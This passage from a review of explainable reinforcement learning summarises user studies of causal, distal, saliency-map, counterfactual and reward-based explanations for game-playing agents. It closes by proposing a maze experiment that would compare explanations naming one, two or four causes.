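The study doesn't settle whether the shorter, abstract explanations are better than the detailed ones or just as good. The abstract explanations reliably beat having none and the detailed ones did not (p = 0.097), but a direct comparison between the two causal versions found no reliable difference. The width of the intervals implies that scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 0.7 points four times out of five would take about 250 people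 per group, and this study had 30.

The study also says little about cutting the middle out of a causal chain, because the chains in this game were so short.

People rated the abstract explanations 0.74 to 1.01 points higher than the relevant-variable ones, on a 5-point scale, for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Their ratings of how well they understood did not reliably differ (p = 0.316), although their predictions did. None of the four trust ratings differed reliably between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that this agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, an explanation that raised trust would have been harmful.

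### Adding the agent's next step

The follow-up study in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compared the original causal explanations with distal explanations, which add a later action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking after training marines. Each of 90 people saw three scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal ones, and answered four questions about each scenario.

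| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both figures for the causal explanations in the first scenario.)

The distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but reliably beat the causal ones only in the building task. In that task, people said what they themselves would do next to help the agent, whereas in the other two scenarios they predicted what the agent would do. An explanation that includes the next step in a shared plan may give away much of the answer. The researchers say further work is needed to find out why the gain was so large in this task.

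Ratings followed the same pattern. In the building task, 42% of participants gave the distal explanations the top rating for understanding, and 19% gave it to the causal ones. In the rescue task, 35% gave the top rating to the distal explanations and 37% to the causal ones. The distal explanations were longer and never did reliably worse than the causal ones, but they also contained different information, so we can't separate the effects of length and content.

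The researchers had decided to include later actions after asking 30 people to write their own explanations of an agent's behaviour. In the 240 explanations, people most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of its situation, followed by time, mainly what the agent would do later. But each person had predicted the agent's next action just before writing, which may have led them to think about the future.

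### Identifying the goal

Someone can predict an agent's next move without knowing its goal. To test whether people could identify the goal, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these pills make edible, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. People saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had.

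The 100 participants each saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each:

- a video of what the agent did from a similar moment in its training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
- a sentence stating its next action;
- a saliency map for its next action, made with SARFA.

They also said how confident they were in each answer and, after each kind of explanation, how well it had helped them understand the goal. The two middle columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers.

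| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People rated the video and the sentence about the next action almost equally for understanding, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. With the saliency map, they were confident in almost half of their answers but did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals.

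People given the reward forecast did better than chance overall, mainly because of the agent whose goal was to die. It was the only agent with negative forecasts, so people could identify it from the sign alone, and they got it right 50.5% of the time. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With the next-action sentence, people did best on survival, at 46.5%, but they chose survival in 144 of 400 answers. Someone who chose it that often at random would have got 36% of the survival questions right.

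The study doesn't show that videos are the best explanations of single actions. A video of the agent playing shows its behaviour over several steps, which naturally helps people discover its goal, and no group watched ordinary play without an explanation. A single next action usually fits several goals, so a sentence giving only that action couldn't have been enough to identify the goal, however it was worded. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the instructions confusing, that the survey had no attention checks, and that the agents didn't always play well for their own goals.

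### Saliency maps and altered frames

A saliency map can still help people when the agent relies on something odd and visible. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to use hint pixels at the top of the screen. Without saliency maps, 68% said that this agent mainly used the ball. When they watched again with the maps, 68% said that it used the hint pixels, and 58% judged the other agent's strategy more robust. Seeing the videos a second time may also have helped, but it can hardly explain why so many people noticed the hints.

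In Ms Pac-Man, where nothing as strange happens, the results are weaker. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested the method mentioned earlier that scores whole objects instead of pixels. The method's maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting the agent's moves, though the results varied a lot between situations. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found similarly weak results for image classifiers in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. People learned from the maps about some features the network responded to, but the maps gave them very limited help in predicting its answers for new images.

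Huber, Weitz and André (2021) asked whether maps become more useful when people see them on well-chosen moments. They made video summaries of three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards. For half of the 133 participants, they picked the moments at random. For the other half, they used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied moments where the choice of action matters a lot. It measures the importance of a state $s$ by how much better the agent's best action is than its second best:

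$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

Half of each group also saw saliency maps on the videos. Everyone then chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. People who saw the important moments did better, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). The maps didn't reliably change how well people did with either kind of summary (p = 0.965 and 0.514) or how satisfied they were.

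This may be partly because these particular maps were flawed. The researchers had checked them by scrambling the network's layers one at a time, and found that the maps didn't properly reflect the last layers, where the network chooses between actions. People can't learn why an agent chose an action from a map that looks much the same for different choices. So when an explanation fails to help, an explainer should check whether it was accurate before blaming its format.

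A test of altered frames had a better result. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) showed people five important moments for each of three Ms Pac-Man agents. One group saw only the original frames and the agent's actions. Two other groups could also move a slider that changed each frame into one where the agent would supposedly act differently. One group's altered frames came from Olson and colleagues' method, and the other's came from GANterfactual-RL. People then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent and earned a point for each agent they got right.

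| Explanation | People | Strategy score (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Frames from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Frames from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL's frames did reliably better than both the original frames alone (p = 0.001) and the older method's frames (p = 0.038). But the researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered frames, which couldn't happen to anyone shown only the original frames. Each group started with about 30 people, and the exclusions may have left the GANterfactual-RL group with more diligent participants than the group shown only the original frames.

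The frames were also often wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed generated Ms Pac-Man frames back to the agents, the ones from GANterfactual-RL produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and the ones from the older method 20% to 28%. People apparently still learned from them which objects mattered. That helps with recognising a strategy, but someone who relied on one of these frames to predict a particular move could easily be misled.

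Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose an agent. All three groups did about equally well when asked which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. A reckless agent can score a lot of points by eating ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. Neither method's altered frames raised people's satisfaction, which averaged 3.77 out of 5 with the original frames alone and 3.20 with the older method's frames. Some participants complained about visual flaws.

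More realistic alternatives may help with prediction. *RACCER* (2023) reports that people predicted an agent's behaviour better when shown RACCER's reachable counterfactual states than when shown GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals. People in the GANterfactual-RL group were right 71% of the time. The study had only these two groups, so it can't show how well people would have done without any explanation.

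Explanations based on rewards have also done fairly well. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), people used the separate values for each part of the reward to rank an agent's priorities. Huber and colleagues report that participants reached 60% of the maximum score, compared with 37% in the earlier study of saliency maps. The tasks and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough.

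### What happens when explanations get longer

The studies so far changed the kind of explanation and usually its length. Older research on other kinds of program varied length more directly. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for an imaginary program that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same conditions appeared, and whether the rules introduced new concepts.

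People then did three tasks, which translate easily to the maze. In *simulation*, they predicted the program's answer ("a guard is near and the shield is off, so what will the agent do?"). In *verification*, they checked whether a given answer fit the rules. In the *counterfactual* task, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer ("what if the shield were on?"). Lage and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and how easy people found each explanation to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and for both food and medicine.

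*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper with a similar design, suggests how large these effects are. Each step up in length added between 3 and 4 seconds to the response time across its two settings, and each new concept added about 5 or 8 seconds, depending on the setting. Longer explanations also got lower ratings. But length had little effect on accuracy, so people mostly seem to have coped with harder explanations by taking more time, which someone watching a fast game may not have.

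People also answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions instead of giving it a name. So if an explainer merges the guard and the shield into the single cause "exposed", the explanation may be slower to use for a listener who first has to learn what the word means.

Other studies, which Lage and colleagues summarise, reached different conclusions about length because they measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how complete and accurate explanations of a recommendation system were, and found in a qualitative study that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of the system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) found that people had more trouble predicting a model of house prices when its explanation was longer. Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that very detailed explanations of medical advice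 increased trust but made people rely on the advice too much, while short or missing explanations had the opposite effects.

Showing people more of an agent's behaviour can also mislead them. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared ways of choosing video highlights. The summary that covered every aspect of the agent's behaviour left people the least confident in their answers. Half of its highlights showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure what to do, so people underestimated how well the agent performed.

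We can't tell from people's ratings how long an explanation should be. Blom and colleagues found that people usually preferred longer explanations of a logical system's conclusions, but didn't test whether these led to better decisions. The small expert study of CausalXRL tested predictions, but it compared a causal graph with a different kind of information, not a short explanation with a long one.

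### Comparing one, two and four causes

To isolate the number of causes, a researcher could use a slightly more complicated maze agent. Suppose that it turns back only when a guard is near ($G = 1$), its shield is off ($N = 1$), the guard is facing it ($F = 1$), and there is no alcove to hide in ($K = 1$):

$$A = G \times N \times F \times K$$

Whenever the agent turns back, all four facts pass the but-for test. One group of people would hear only about the guard, another about the guard and the shield, and a third about all four facts. Everyone would watch the same agent and hear only true causes.

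The explanations should also predict the agent equally well in familiar situations, or the shorter ones would start at a disadvantage. The researcher can arrange this by having people watch beforehand only mazes where the shield is off, any guards face the agent, and there are no alcoves. Then only the presence of a guard varies, and all three explanations predict the agent perfectly.

The test would have 12 familiar and 12 new situations, with the explanation no longer on the screen. A guard is near in six of the familiar situations and all of the new ones. The agent turns back in six of the new situations. It doesn't in the other six because one of the remaining conditions fails: the shield is on in two, the guard faces away in two, and there is an alcove in two. The table shows how many predictions someone would get right by treating the explanation as the whole rule.

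| Causes mentioned | Familiar situations | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 12 | 8 |
| Four | 12 | 12 |

The extra causes don't help in the familiar situations, so if the group that heard four causes did worse or answered more slowly there, that would show the drawback of a longer explanation. In the new situations, the extra causes help only if people remember and use them. Someone who heard all four but remembers only the guard and the shield would get 8 right, no more than someone who heard two. If the four-cause group averaged fewer right answers than the two-cause group, the longer explanation would have done harm even where its information was needed.

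Two more groups would help to interpret the results. One would watch the videos without an explanation, to show how much people learn from the videos alone. The other would get an explanation that mentions only the guard, but describes its patrol in enough detail to be as long as the explanation with four causes. Comparing the two explanations would separate the effect of more root causes from the effect of more words.

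People should also say how confident they are in each prediction. A short explanation that works in familiar mazes could leave people confident and wrong in new ones. The researcher would not detect this problem from ratings of satisfaction or trust. The researcher could also repeat the test a day later to see which causes people still remember.

About 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one prediction in twelve between two groups, if scores vary as much relative to the maximum as they did in the StarCraft study. Five groups would need about 350 people, roughly three times as many as in that study. The same design would work for an agent trained from pixels, but the researcher would first have to confirm by intervention that the four named facts affect its choices.
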